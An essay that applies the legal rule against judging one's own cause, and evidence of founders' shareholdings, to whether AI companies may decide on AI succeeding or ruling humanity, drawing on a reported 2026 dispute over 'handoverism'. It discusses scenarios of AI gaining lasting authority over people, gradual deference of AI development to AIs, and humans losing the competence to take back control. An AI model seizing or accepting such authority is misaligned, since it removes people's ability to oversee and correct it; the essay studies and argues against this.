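# Conflicts of interest and unrepresentative values as grounds for barring AI builders from deciding whether AI succeeds humanity

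## The decision at issue and the two arguments against AI builders making it

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), succession means AI systems taking humanity's place as the beings who direct the future. Some of the people who build AI expect this to happen, and a few would welcome it. Who may decide whether it happens is a separate question from whether it would be good. AI builders are the founders, executives, investors and research staff of the organisations that develop the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They are closest to the decision and know the technology best, but there are two arguments for barring them from making it on everyone's behalf. The first is that they would be judging their own case, since their money, reputations and convictions are at stake. The second is that their values differ too much from those of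 the people who would have to live with the result.

### Handover and replacement

Succession covers two outcomes that people judge very differently. In a *handover*, humans survive but give AI lasting authority over the direction of society. In a *replacement*, humans die out or dwindle and AI systems carry on in their place. *Successionism* is the view that it would be good for suitable AI to replace humanity, or that nobody should resist this.

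Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, drew a similar distinction in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". As Parekh (2026) paraphrases him in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Alexander uses "successionism" for the belief that AI should rule the Earth even if it steamrolls human interests, which almost everyone in AI safety opposes. "Handoverism" is the belief that people should keep putting their own interests first, and that aligned AIs (systems whose goals reliably match what people want of them) may serve those interests best if they are in control. Alexander finds this plausible. His distinction depends on whose interests come first rather than on who survives, so it differs slightly from the definitions above. If people installed an AI regime that then kept them alive but ignored their wishes, it would still be a handover by those definitions, but it would look to Alexander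 like something successionists want.

Support for one outcome is therefore not evidence of support for the other. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts meeting both camps in her first weeks in San Francisco. She overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she did not think this view, successionism, was common or popular. Support for handover seemed ordinary to her. A man who builds AI at one of the large companies told her that permanent rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he could see no other option once superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives. He thought it much better than everybody dying. He is not a successionist, and he barely supports handover. If pollsters asked only whether AI will end up in charge, they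 would count him with people who look forward to human extinction.

Handover and replacement overlap in one case. Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last, and quotes the instruction he would give a godlike AI, "please arrange the world as you see fit". An AI with that instruction could also decide whether humans carry on, so anyone who agrees to this kind of handover gives up their say over replacement too. Alexander's condition is that we first "determine to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. He is an essayist rather than an AI builder, but the people best placed to check alignment work for the companies, so it matters a good deal who has to be satisfied.

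### The dispute of October to December 2026

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI policy, attacked what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines are bound to take over from people in steering society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they think it good. He rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" and argued that believers had misjudged the speed of the change. They would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is, he said, if they had been told five or ten years ago what AI can do today. He also allowed that he could be wrong, and that people may have to abandon many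 basic tenets of liberalism if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones.

OpenAI put an adapted text of the lecture on its website on 18 November. In an author's note to *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball states that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. He had said the same of the whole blog in August, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). So even a senior executive writing on OpenAI's own site does not commit the company to his views.

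Nobody has measured well how common the consensus is. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, as does a higher share of the people in core roles inside them. The estimate is weak evidence because it comes from a newcomer after a few weeks of conversations.

On 25 November, the news site Axios linked the dispute to a particular company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that a consensus had formed "among some employees" that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and "some employees" could mean a dozen people or several hundred. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,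 has advocated human control in many public remarks and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also cited a product slide, several years old, that had come to light in litigation and described the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is evidence that somebody at Anthropic once put the idea in those words, but it is poor evidence of the company's policy at the time and even weaker evidence of its policy now.

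Rival executives had already begun to speak up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference in November (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

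Amodei answered the Axios report within the day. He wrote that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI systems and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He complained that the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

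Amodei's distinction is fair, and under it most of the remarks that Mills had collected do not count against him. In February 2026 he had said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had imagined AI systems running research projects and giving orders to human scientists. Neither amounts to lasting authority over the direction of society. A passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" comes closer. It sketches a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". Whoever allocates a society's resources has a large part in governing it. But Amodei offered this as one possibility among others, and added that the system of rewards could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026)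 included the observation that his reply did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Castro noted that Amodei did point to earlier essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejected the denial, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. (Parekh names one, the co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke of expecting a "handoff" in a 2025 interview.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), writing that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements as far as he knows. The closest he found to an exception was a slide in a 2023 Anthropic presentation, possibly the one Mills described, and he doubted that it had full corporate approval. He was more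 worried that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have anything other than handover in mind. Most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is "deeply unwanted", he wrote, but "They do not have a better solution." The only less bad alternative he could find was not to build superintelligent AI at all.

Mowshowitz's doubt is harder to answer. Even if Amodei's denial is sincere, it shows the public only what he wants, not what will happen if his company and its competitors keep building systems that they ultimately cannot control.

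In this quarrel, Amodei also made an early version of the argument from interest against other AI builders. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human agency but build much the same products as everyone else. Mowshowitz thought the position that the Axios report attributed to "top AI executives" came largely from OpenAI. If they are right, some of the loudest defences of human control have a commercial motive too. By 1 December the subject had reached the opinion pages of Time, where Marshall (2026) warned in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

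### How builders could decide without a vote

AI builders could decide whether AI succeeds humanity through ordinary product and research decisions, without presenting any of them as a decision about succession. Almost nobody in this dispute imagines a company announcing a handover and everyone else complying.

When Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, it makes a choice about the relation between people and AI. Many would call it the right choice, but the company made it and could revise it. Another developer could train a system to act on its own view of what is good for people. Everyone who came to depend on that system would live under a decision they had no part in.

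AI builders can also influence the outcome by choosing when to release a system. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, examined a proposal that Alexander had defended and called "plan C". Under this plan, well-intentioned companies build very powerful and dangerous AI with as long a lead as they can get, work on making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals overtake them. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as the plans of people who openly want to dominate, since both assume that we are the good guys and so must get there first. A private company would judge which companies are careful, how safe is safe enough, and when to release the result to the rest of the world. Companies may already be deliberating about something similar. Castro cites an Axios report of 24 November,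 based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to ask whether some of their internal models could safely be released at all.

Reliance on AI can also become hard to undo. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes frankly where this could lead. By deferring to AIs, it means having them do virtually all the work of developing their more capable successors, manage outside risks, and make strategic decisions. The case for planning such a step is that avoiding it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as systems improve. A company might get there gradually. It might first let AI write its code because that is faster. Its staff would review all the code, then only samples, then summaries prepared by another AI. Eventually each model would do most of the work of building the next, and a company that insisted on doing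 the job by hand would fall behind. The early stages are already happening. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. Writing code under human direction is not handover, and Amodei has warned against letting AI build new generations of AI without adequate human supervision, but relying on AI for coding can make each further step towards handover look small.

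Taking back control from AIs may be harder than it sounds. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that human institutions can remain "intact on paper" while losing the competence to do it. People who only advise AIs, answer their questions and read their proposals stay involved, but they no longer practise the work. A parliament could keep all its legal powers and have no member or official who understood the systems it was supposed to govern.

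Some AI builders feel that competition makes the decision for them. Teslo, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, says that some people in San Francisco want an external force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. In the same exchange, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observed that, whatever their original goal, "organizations converge to bringing it about faster". A single builder may therefore have little power over the outcome, but this does not show that builders as a group have little, because the competition consists of their own decisions to train, release and rely on these systems, and nobody outside the group makes those decisions. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) makes roughly this charge against the companies, saying that they profess respect for democracy but deploy extremely dangerous technology unilaterally, without people's consent.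 Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would enter into a handover, and on the gradual path there may be no point at which anybody seeks it.

### The two arguments

If builders can decide in this way, it makes sense to ask whether they may. The argument from stake runs as follows.

1. AI builders have a substantial personal stake, in money, reputation or conviction, in whether and how succession happens.
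2. People with such a stake in a question may not decide it on behalf of others.
3. Therefore AI builders may not decide on humanity's behalf whether succession happens.

The argument from unrepresentativeness has the same conclusion but different premises. Here, a group making a decision is unrepresentative if its values differ systematically from those of the people the decision binds.

1. The values of AI builders differ systematically, on matters that bear on succession, from the values of the people whom the decision would bind.
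2. A group whose values differ in this way lacks the authority to decide for those people.
3. Therefore AI builders may not decide on humanity's behalf whether succession happens.

Both arguments are logically valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, and all the difficulty lies in the premises. The first premise of each argument is a factual claim. Evidence about builders' shareholdings, careers and stated beliefs can test the claim about their stakes, and opinion research can test the claim about their values. The second premise of each is a principle. The principle about stakes generalises an old legal rule that no one may be judge in their own cause. The principle about values has less precedent behind it. Judges, doctors and central bankers differ from the public in many ways, and few people think that this alone strips them of authority. The argument about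 values therefore needs the qualification "on matters that bear on succession", which excludes irrelevant differences such as an unusual taste in novels. It could matter a great deal, however, if builders cared unusually little whether the beings who inherit the future are human.

Neither argument depends on the other. A researcher who has given away all her shares, will retire next month, and has never published anything on the future of humanity has almost no stake in the decision. She may still sincerely believe that a mind's biology has no moral importance and that a universe full of happy machines would be as good as one with people in it. If most of the people bound by the decision reject that view, she is unrepresentative, and giving away her shares did not change that. A schoolteacher whose opinions on these questions match the public average is representative, but he has something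 to gain if his pension fund is heavily invested in AI companies. Whether an ordinary pension saver's stake is large enough to disqualify anyone is a separate question.

Conflicts of interest and unrepresentative values probably occur together in practice. Someone who believes that AI will and should inherit the world has a reason to go and work on it, and the work comes with shares. The two arguments should still be kept separate, because rebutting one does not rebut the other and because they call for different remedies. A person with a financial interest can sell it or withdraw from the decision, while an unrepresentative group needs to include other people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore applies both remedies to a related question, the speed of AI development. She proposes a citizens' assembly that is representative of humanity's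 diversity and independent of the leading AI companies and of national governments. An assembly could meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, a thousand people drawn by lot from the whole world would be representative, but they would not be independent if each held stock options in the companies.

Both arguments are about who may decide, not whether succession would be good. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company may still reach the correct verdict. Because the arguments don't depend on which answer a builder favors, they apply to Wang and Altman as much as to any enthusiast for handover. If a stake or unusual values disqualify a builder from approving succession on everyone's behalf, they also disqualify a builder from permanently rejecting it.

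Some of the strongest advocates of handover argue from its likely results rather than from anyone's standing to decide on it. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs, on the ground that they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. The author responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings in expectation, since there is a real chance that digital minds will end up without rights. That may be correct, but a person who accepted the whole argument could still deny that an AI company has the authority to act on it.

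## The rule that no one may judge their own cause

The argument from stake relies on a rule that lawyers call *nemo iudex in causa sua*, or no one may be judge in their own cause (the own-cause rule). Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, counts the rule against bias as one of the two pillars of natural justice, along with the right to a hearing. Courts have spent centuries working out which stakes count and why, and much of their reasoning carries over to AI builders. Some of it does not, because the rule was developed for judges, and people outside courtrooms often rightly decide things in which they have an interest.

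### From Roman law to Dr Bonham's Case

The emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code provides that no one shall judge his own cause. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule notes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) that the older Theodosian Code seems to derive the principle from the rule of evidence that nobody may testify for himself. In England, the principle was first based on the number of people a judgment requires. According to D.E.C. Yale in *Iudex in propria causa* (1974), the earliest writers on English law held that it takes three: a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. In their view, if one person fills two of these roles, the dispute may still produce a winner but not a proper judgment.

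The leading early case is Dr Bonham's, which Chief Justice Edward Coke decided in 1610. Thomas Bonham practised medicine in London with a Cambridge degree but without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College, which by statute could keep half of every fine it imposed, fined and imprisoned him. Coke held, in the passage reproduced in vLex's *English Law*, that the College's censors could not be "judges, ministers and parties" at once, passing sentence, issuing the summons and taking half the fine. The censors presumably knew more about medicine than the judges did, but their expertise did not exempt them from the rule. They also stood to gain little personally. Vermeule points out that the fines would have gone to the College's treasury, and that Coke objected at least as strongly to its power to imprison, which brought in no money. Even in this early case, then, the conflict lay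 as much in the censors' institutional role as in their personal finances.

### What courts count as an interest

The simplest interest is a shareholding. *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) concerned an injunction that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld in favour of a canal company in which he owned several thousand pounds' worth of shares. The other side did not know about the shares, and he had forgotten them himself. As the House of Lords recounted in 1999, the House in 1852 set his decision aside because he owned the shares, without asking whether a reasonable person would have suspected him of bias. Lord Campbell said that no one could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree".

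Later judges applied the rule even to very small holdings, but the parties may waive their objection after a judge discloses an interest. In 1858 Lord Wensleydale withdrew from a railway appeal because he held shares in the company, even though counsel told him they did not mind. Disclosure alone does not entitle a judge to continue, because only the parties can waive the objection. If the analogy holds, it is not enough for an AI company to be candid about what it stands to gain. Someone would also have to waive the objection on humanity's behalf, and it is hard to see who could.

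In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a village mayor who tried people from across his county for breaking the state's prohibition law. He collected costs when he convicted a defendant, $12 in Tumey's case, and nothing when he acquitted one. Between May and December 1923 these cases brought him $696.35 on top of his salary. Ohio's lawyers argued that such sums were too small to sway a magistrate. Chief Justice Taft agreed that $12 would doubtless not sway some mayors, but he held that a procedure is unlawful if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Because this test concerns how the position would affect an ordinary person, the integrity of the particular mayor is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, so is the integrity of a particular AI company's chief executive.

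Taft also objected to the mayor's responsibility for the village's finances, since the village kept a share of the fines and the mayor had said he would keep the "Liquor Court" going only if the village needed the money. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court let a conviction stand because the mayor had only judicial duties and drew the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), it overturned a conviction because the mayor, though he took no fee himself, was responsible for the finances of a village that got a substantial part of its funds from his court. An engineer with a fixed salary and no shares looks more like the mayor in *Dugan*, while an executive who has to keep an AI company solvent looks more like the one in *Ward*.

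English judges have made a similar distinction. They ask whether the outcome could realistically and directly affect the judge's interest, according to Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999), a summary of a Court of Appeal ruling. Under this test, the schoolteacher whose pension fund holds some AI shares would probably not be disqualified.

In November 1998 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from arrest and extradition to Spain over alleged crimes against humanity. Amnesty International had intervened to argue for that result. One judge in the majority, Lord Hoffmann, had no financial interest in the case, but he was the unpaid chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. Pinochet's lawyers discovered this only after the judgment. Although they did not allege that he was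 actually biased, the House of Lords (1999) set the decision aside.

Until then, only an interest in money or property had disqualified a judge automatically. Lord Browne-Wilkinson saw no reason in principle to limit the rule to those interests. Civil cases are usually about money, so a financial interest usually makes the judge a judge in his own cause. If a case is about promoting a cause, the same reasoning applies to a judge who is promoting it with one of the parties. He tied this conclusion to the facts of the case. Amnesty was a party to the appeal, it had joined to argue for a particular result, and Lord Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity with the same aim. Without facts like these, a judge who helps to run a charity can still hear cases that involve charities. Lord Goff added that the conclusion did not depend on Lord Hoffmann's holding any view about whether Pinochet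 should be extradited.

Lord Hoffmann was therefore disqualified because of his position in an organisation with an objective, not because of his opinions. Oddly, the same rule could disqualify a director of an AI company whose stated mission was to bring about handover, even if she had sold her shares and privately had doubts. This part of the law would not disqualify a researcher who privately hoped that machines would succeed humanity but held no such position.

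*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) applied the rule to a judge whom an interested party had helped to elect. A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay $50 million to a smaller coal operator and his companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won, refused to step aside and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict. He had no financial stake in the case, and nobody proved that he had made a deal with Blankenship. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have stepped aside, because similar fears of bias arise when a man "chooses the judge in his own cause". Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, listed forty questions that the majority had left open about how to apply its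 standard. They are fair questions, but the central point is not in much doubt. An AI company would not escape the own-cause rule by referring the question of succession to a panel that it had picked and paid for.

### Apparent bias

In *Dimes* and *Pinochet*, the judge's interest alone was enough for automatic disqualification. For other connections, such as a friendship with one of the parties, English courts have to examine the facts to decide whether there is apparent bias. The test, from the House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually cited as *Porter v Magill*, doesn't require proof of actual bias. It is enough if a fair-minded observer, informed of the facts, would think bias a real possibility.

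An auditor was accused of bias while investigating Westminster City Council's sale of homes at a discount that, according to Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*, cost the city £31 million. During the investigation, he announced provisional findings of misconduct at a televised press conference, beside a stack of ring binders that a security guard was apparently protecting. When the people under investigation asked him to stand down, he wrote "I am not biased" and promised to judge impartially. Lord Hope remarked that "protestations of that kind are unlikely to be helpful", and agreed with a lower court judge who had given them no weight. But he held that there was no apparent bias. The press conference was self-promotion and a mistake, but the auditor had stressed that his findings were provisional, and he later cleared three people he had provisionally been minded to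 find against.

The same test applies to judges' beliefs. In the House of Lords' *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), a Palestinian asylum seeker objected that Lady Cosgrove, the judge who had dismissed her petition, belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose journal had printed fervently pro-Israeli articles. The objection failed because Lady Cosgrove had never said or done anything to adopt those views, and the fair-minded observer, whom Lord Hope describes as someone who reads the article as well as the headlines, would not attribute them to her just because she was a member. Lord Hope wrote that if she had adopted them "by word or deed", he would have had no difficulty in finding apparent bias. Lord Walker agreed with the result "rather less readily" because he thought belonging to such an association meant a good deal more than subscribing to a newspaper.

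Together, *Porter* and *Helow* distinguish prejudgement from merely having opinions. An employee of an AI company whose colleagues discuss handover at lunch is in Lady Cosgrove's position. Someone who has published essays arguing that machines ought to replace us is not in that position, and perhaps neither is someone who has publicly sworn that machines never will. A company's assurance that it would decide in everybody's interest would get little weight, like the auditor's assurance in *Porter*.

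### Accuracy, confidence and equality

In a short passage of *Leviathan* (1651) that Vermeule quotes, Thomas Hobbes gave three reasons why an interest should disqualify an arbitrator. People act for their own benefit, so an interested arbitrator is unfit. Even if he were fit, equity would entitle the other side to be judge as well. And nobody can be obliged to trust a man who stands to gain from the verdict. These arguments, from accuracy, equality and confidence, usually support the same conclusion, but rebutting each one would take different facts.

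Accuracy is the most familiar reason for the rule. John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and James Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment". Psychologists can test this claim. Even if it is true, bias has to be weighed against ignorance, since a disinterested novice may be wrong more often than an interested expert. If accuracy were the only thing at issue, AI builders could reasonably reply that they understand the systems and most of their possible replacements do not.

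But accuracy does not explain these cases well. In *Dimes*, the House of Lords set aside Lord Cottenham's decision, considered the merits afresh and reached the same conclusion. A new panel ruled in March 1999 that Pinochet could still be extradited, though on far fewer charges. West Virginia's highest court reheard *Caperton* without Benjamin and found for Massey again. Replacing the judge made little or no difference to who won in each case, yet few lawyers would say that this made the first hearing acceptable. Someone who cares only about accuracy can still answer that courts are poor at detecting bias case by case, so a flat rule prevents more errors than it causes. That is a reasonable defence of *Dimes*, but it would be a weak argument for barring a builder who could show that he was unusually reliable.

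Confidence explains *Dimes* more directly. Lord Hewart said in 1924 that justice should "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". In *Davidson v Scottish Ministers*, the House of Lords set out both concerns, that a judge must be free of influences that could distort judgement and must also appear to be free of them. If confidence is what matters, an honest and accurate decision can still be defective because the people who must accept it have reason to doubt it. The weakness of this explanation is that confidence depends on what people think, and a popular AI company with good publicity might have plenty of it. The test in *Porter* partly addresses this, since its observer is informed and need not share the public's mood. But a company could conceivably satisfy even an informed observer that it was honest, and the argument from confidence would then provide no further objection to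 it.

The argument from equality would hold even against a judge who was never wrong. Suppose two neighbours dispute a boundary, and one of them is a surveyor who has never made a mistake. She measures the ground and says the wall stands on her land. She is right, and the whole street knows it. Her neighbour can still ask why her word should be final and his should not. "Because I am right" is not much of an answer, since he thought he was right too. On this view, the wrong lies in setting one party over another, and no record of good judgement removes it. A third person could settle the dispute without that wrong. So could a procedure that gave both neighbours an equal say, which means the argument allows people to judge their own cause as long as neither party is set over the other.

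### Decisions outside the courts

The own-cause rule has long applied to people other than judges. In *Porter* it was applied to an auditor, and Local Government Lawyer reports that a tribunal has applied the *Porter* test to a competition investigation into airports. Thomas Jefferson cited the rule in his manual of parliamentary practice as a reason why legislators should not vote on questions in which they have a personal interest. Courts are more lenient with officials than with judges when someone impartial can correct the officials' decisions. In *Porter* the House of Lords did not go through the complaints about the auditor's procedure one by one, because a court could quash his decision and rehear the whole case.

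Locke and Madison applied the rule to politics. Locke used it to explain why people need government, since without one everybody judges and punishes the wrongs done to them, and does it badly. He then made the same argument against absolute monarchs, who "are but men". A subject wronged by such a king has nobody to appeal to, so the king judges his own case, and he also commands a multitude. Locke thought this worse than having no government. He mocked people who would accept such a king as protection from one another, comparing them to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Anyone who would accept permanent rule by one company's AI as protection against another's should have the same worry.

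Madison applied the rule to legislatures. A law about private debts sets creditors against debtors, and legislators belong to one side or the other, so they are both parties and judges. Vermeule, who thinks the rule is a half-truth that lawyers overuse, calls this usage at least doubly metaphorical, since voting is not judging and a legislator's interest in most laws is indirect. Madison did not want to disqualify anybody. He wrote that "the parties are, and must be, themselves the judges," and hoped that a large republic would have so many competing interests that none could easily command a majority.

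The rule begins to look absurd when applied this broadly. A homeowner decides whether to sell her house, a patient decides whether to have an operation, and a baker decides whether to open a shop across the road from another baker. All of them have an interest in what they decide, and the baker may ruin a rival, but nobody expects them to recuse themselves. AI builders can say that they too are private people deciding what to do with their own code and computers.

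The mayor of North College Hill differs from the baker because the mayor's choice bound Tumey, who had opposing interests and could not walk out. The own-cause rule therefore also applies outside the courts when one party's choice binds others who cannot leave and may have opposing interests. The rival baker does not meet this condition, because he can cut his prices or make better bread. The members of a chess club whose committee raises the subscription do not meet it either, because they can resign. A ship's captain in a storm binds everyone aboard and none of them can get off, but she shares their interest in a good decision because she will drown with them if she chooses badly. The rule does apply to a factory owner who fouls a river. He decides what to make because the factory is his, but owning it gives him no authority to decide whether the villagers downstream have to put up with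 the dirty water, so a court decides that.

Elections are an apparent exception to the rule, since voters have interests in the result and bind a minority who mostly cannot leave. They still satisfy equality, even if accuracy suffers, because no single party makes the choice and the people bound by the result take part on equal terms. A vote among an AI company's staff on the future of everyone else could not be defended this way.

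### Whether succession meets the condition

A decision to replace humanity with AI plainly binds people other than those who make it. So does a decision to hand authority to AI, since that authority would extend to people who voted against the handover, never heard of it or were not yet born.

AI builders are more likely to deny that anyone's interests are opposed. A builder who favours handover may sincerely say that he is like the captain, because he and his children will live under the same machines as everybody else. Some interests surely coincide, since hardly anyone wants a disaster. But people can differ over how much risk to run and how soon, whose values the AI should follow, and how much it matters to them to govern themselves. A man who will be rich and famous if the system works may reasonably accept a gamble that a contented farmer would refuse. The builder could still be right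 that everyone's interests agree, but that is part of the dispute, so if his opinion on it were final he would indirectly be judging his own cause. The condition therefore requires only that interests *may* be opposed.

After a worldwide succession, people who objected could not move somewhere else. Locke held that a person who has accepted a government merely by living under it may leave and join another, or start a new one in some empty part of the world. David Hume objected that leaving is too hard for a poor peasant to count as a real choice, and compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep who can leave only by jumping into the ocean. A worldwide succession would make leaving impossible for everyone, not just too hard for some. A handover confined to one country would be a less clear case, since its citizens might emigrate if other countries would take them and could stay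 out of the arrangement themselves.

An appeal is also unlikely to be available. English courts accepted the auditor's role in *Porter* because judges could overturn his decision. If a company hands lasting authority to an AI and turns out to have been wrong, a later court or parliament may have no power to quash the decision, and if AI replaced humanity, there would be no human court left.

The own-cause rule disqualifies people who would otherwise have authority, such as Lord Cottenham. AI builders never had authority over succession, so the rule is not needed against a builder who acts alone, whose lack of authority is objection enough. The rule matters when someone tries to supply that authority, for instance by arguing that experts should decide, or when a government delegates the question to the companies because it has nobody else who understands it. The physicians who fined Bonham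 had expertise and the backing of a statute, and Coke still held that they could not be judges and parties at once.

The own-cause rule is harder to apply when the handover to AI is gradual. A company that releases a coding assistant binds nobody, because customers can decline to buy it, and it may be impossible to identify which later release took away people's power to refuse. The rule applies to decisions that take away that power, so AI builders can fairly say that much of their ordinary work falls outside it. But at present, the builders themselves make most of the judgments about whether a release is such a decision.

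## What AI builders have at stake: money, reputation and belief

AI builders who judge a release usually own shares in the company behind it. Many have also spent their careers on the technology, and a few hold strong views about who should inherit the future. Courts treat money, reputation and belief very differently. The three also push people in different directions. Money is the easiest to measure, but it gives almost nobody a reason to want humanity replaced.

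### Shares and votes at the leading companies

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because the company published a filing in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the filing that each of the seven co-founders owns about 1.4 per cent of the company.

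Dario Amodei has 240,637,980 shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the stock closed at $87.64 on 23 November, which made his holding worth about $21.1 billion. (The true figure is slightly lower, because about 1 per cent of the total consists of options and recently vested or soon-to-vest stock, and options cost money to exercise.) Amodei and the other co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. If he does, he will keep about 48 million shares, worth $4.2 billion at the same price. A 10 per cent rise in the stock would then make him some $420 million richer, whereas less than $700 was enough to disqualify the judge in *Tumey*.

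The founders' pledge is also not legally binding. Anthropic describes their promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They also cannot sell most of their shares yet. Canelakes reports a lockup of up to 365 days, with some shares eligible for release after about 180, so even a founder who wanted to give up the financial interest now would have to wait.

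If every founder keeps the promise, most of the private gain disappears, but donors still have a reason to want the stock to rise, because a higher price means a larger gift. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges. A $1 million pledge from such an employee therefore becomes a $4 million gift, or $8 million if the price doubles. An employee who cares a great deal about malaria could want the price to double even more than a colleague who wants the money for luxuries. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a fund for public benefit, and its board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time the value rises by half. None of this is greed, but it can still create a conflict of interest, as in Dr Bonham's Case, where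 the censors did not keep the fines for themselves.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Since its restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the business, and it received a 26 per cent stake then worth roughly $130 billion (Quartz, 2026). Microsoft took about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest. By the end of 2025, the foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, while its grants for the year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said when he announced the deal that the nonprofit's stake would gain value as the company succeeded (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He meant this as reassurance, since the money pays for good works, but it also means that the body meant to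 hold the company to its mission gains financially when the company grows.

A lawsuit made individual fortunes at OpenAI public. Elon Musk, who helped to found and fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued its leaders, accusing them of abandoning that purpose. At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Musk's lawyer then questioned him about a 2017 line in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the judge had already quoted the entry, together with a sentence about getting out from under Musk, in her order sending the case to trial. The entry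 shows that Brockman's own fortune was on his mind while he and his colleagues were arguing over who should control the organisation, though a diary line picked out by the opposing side doesn't prove much about his character.

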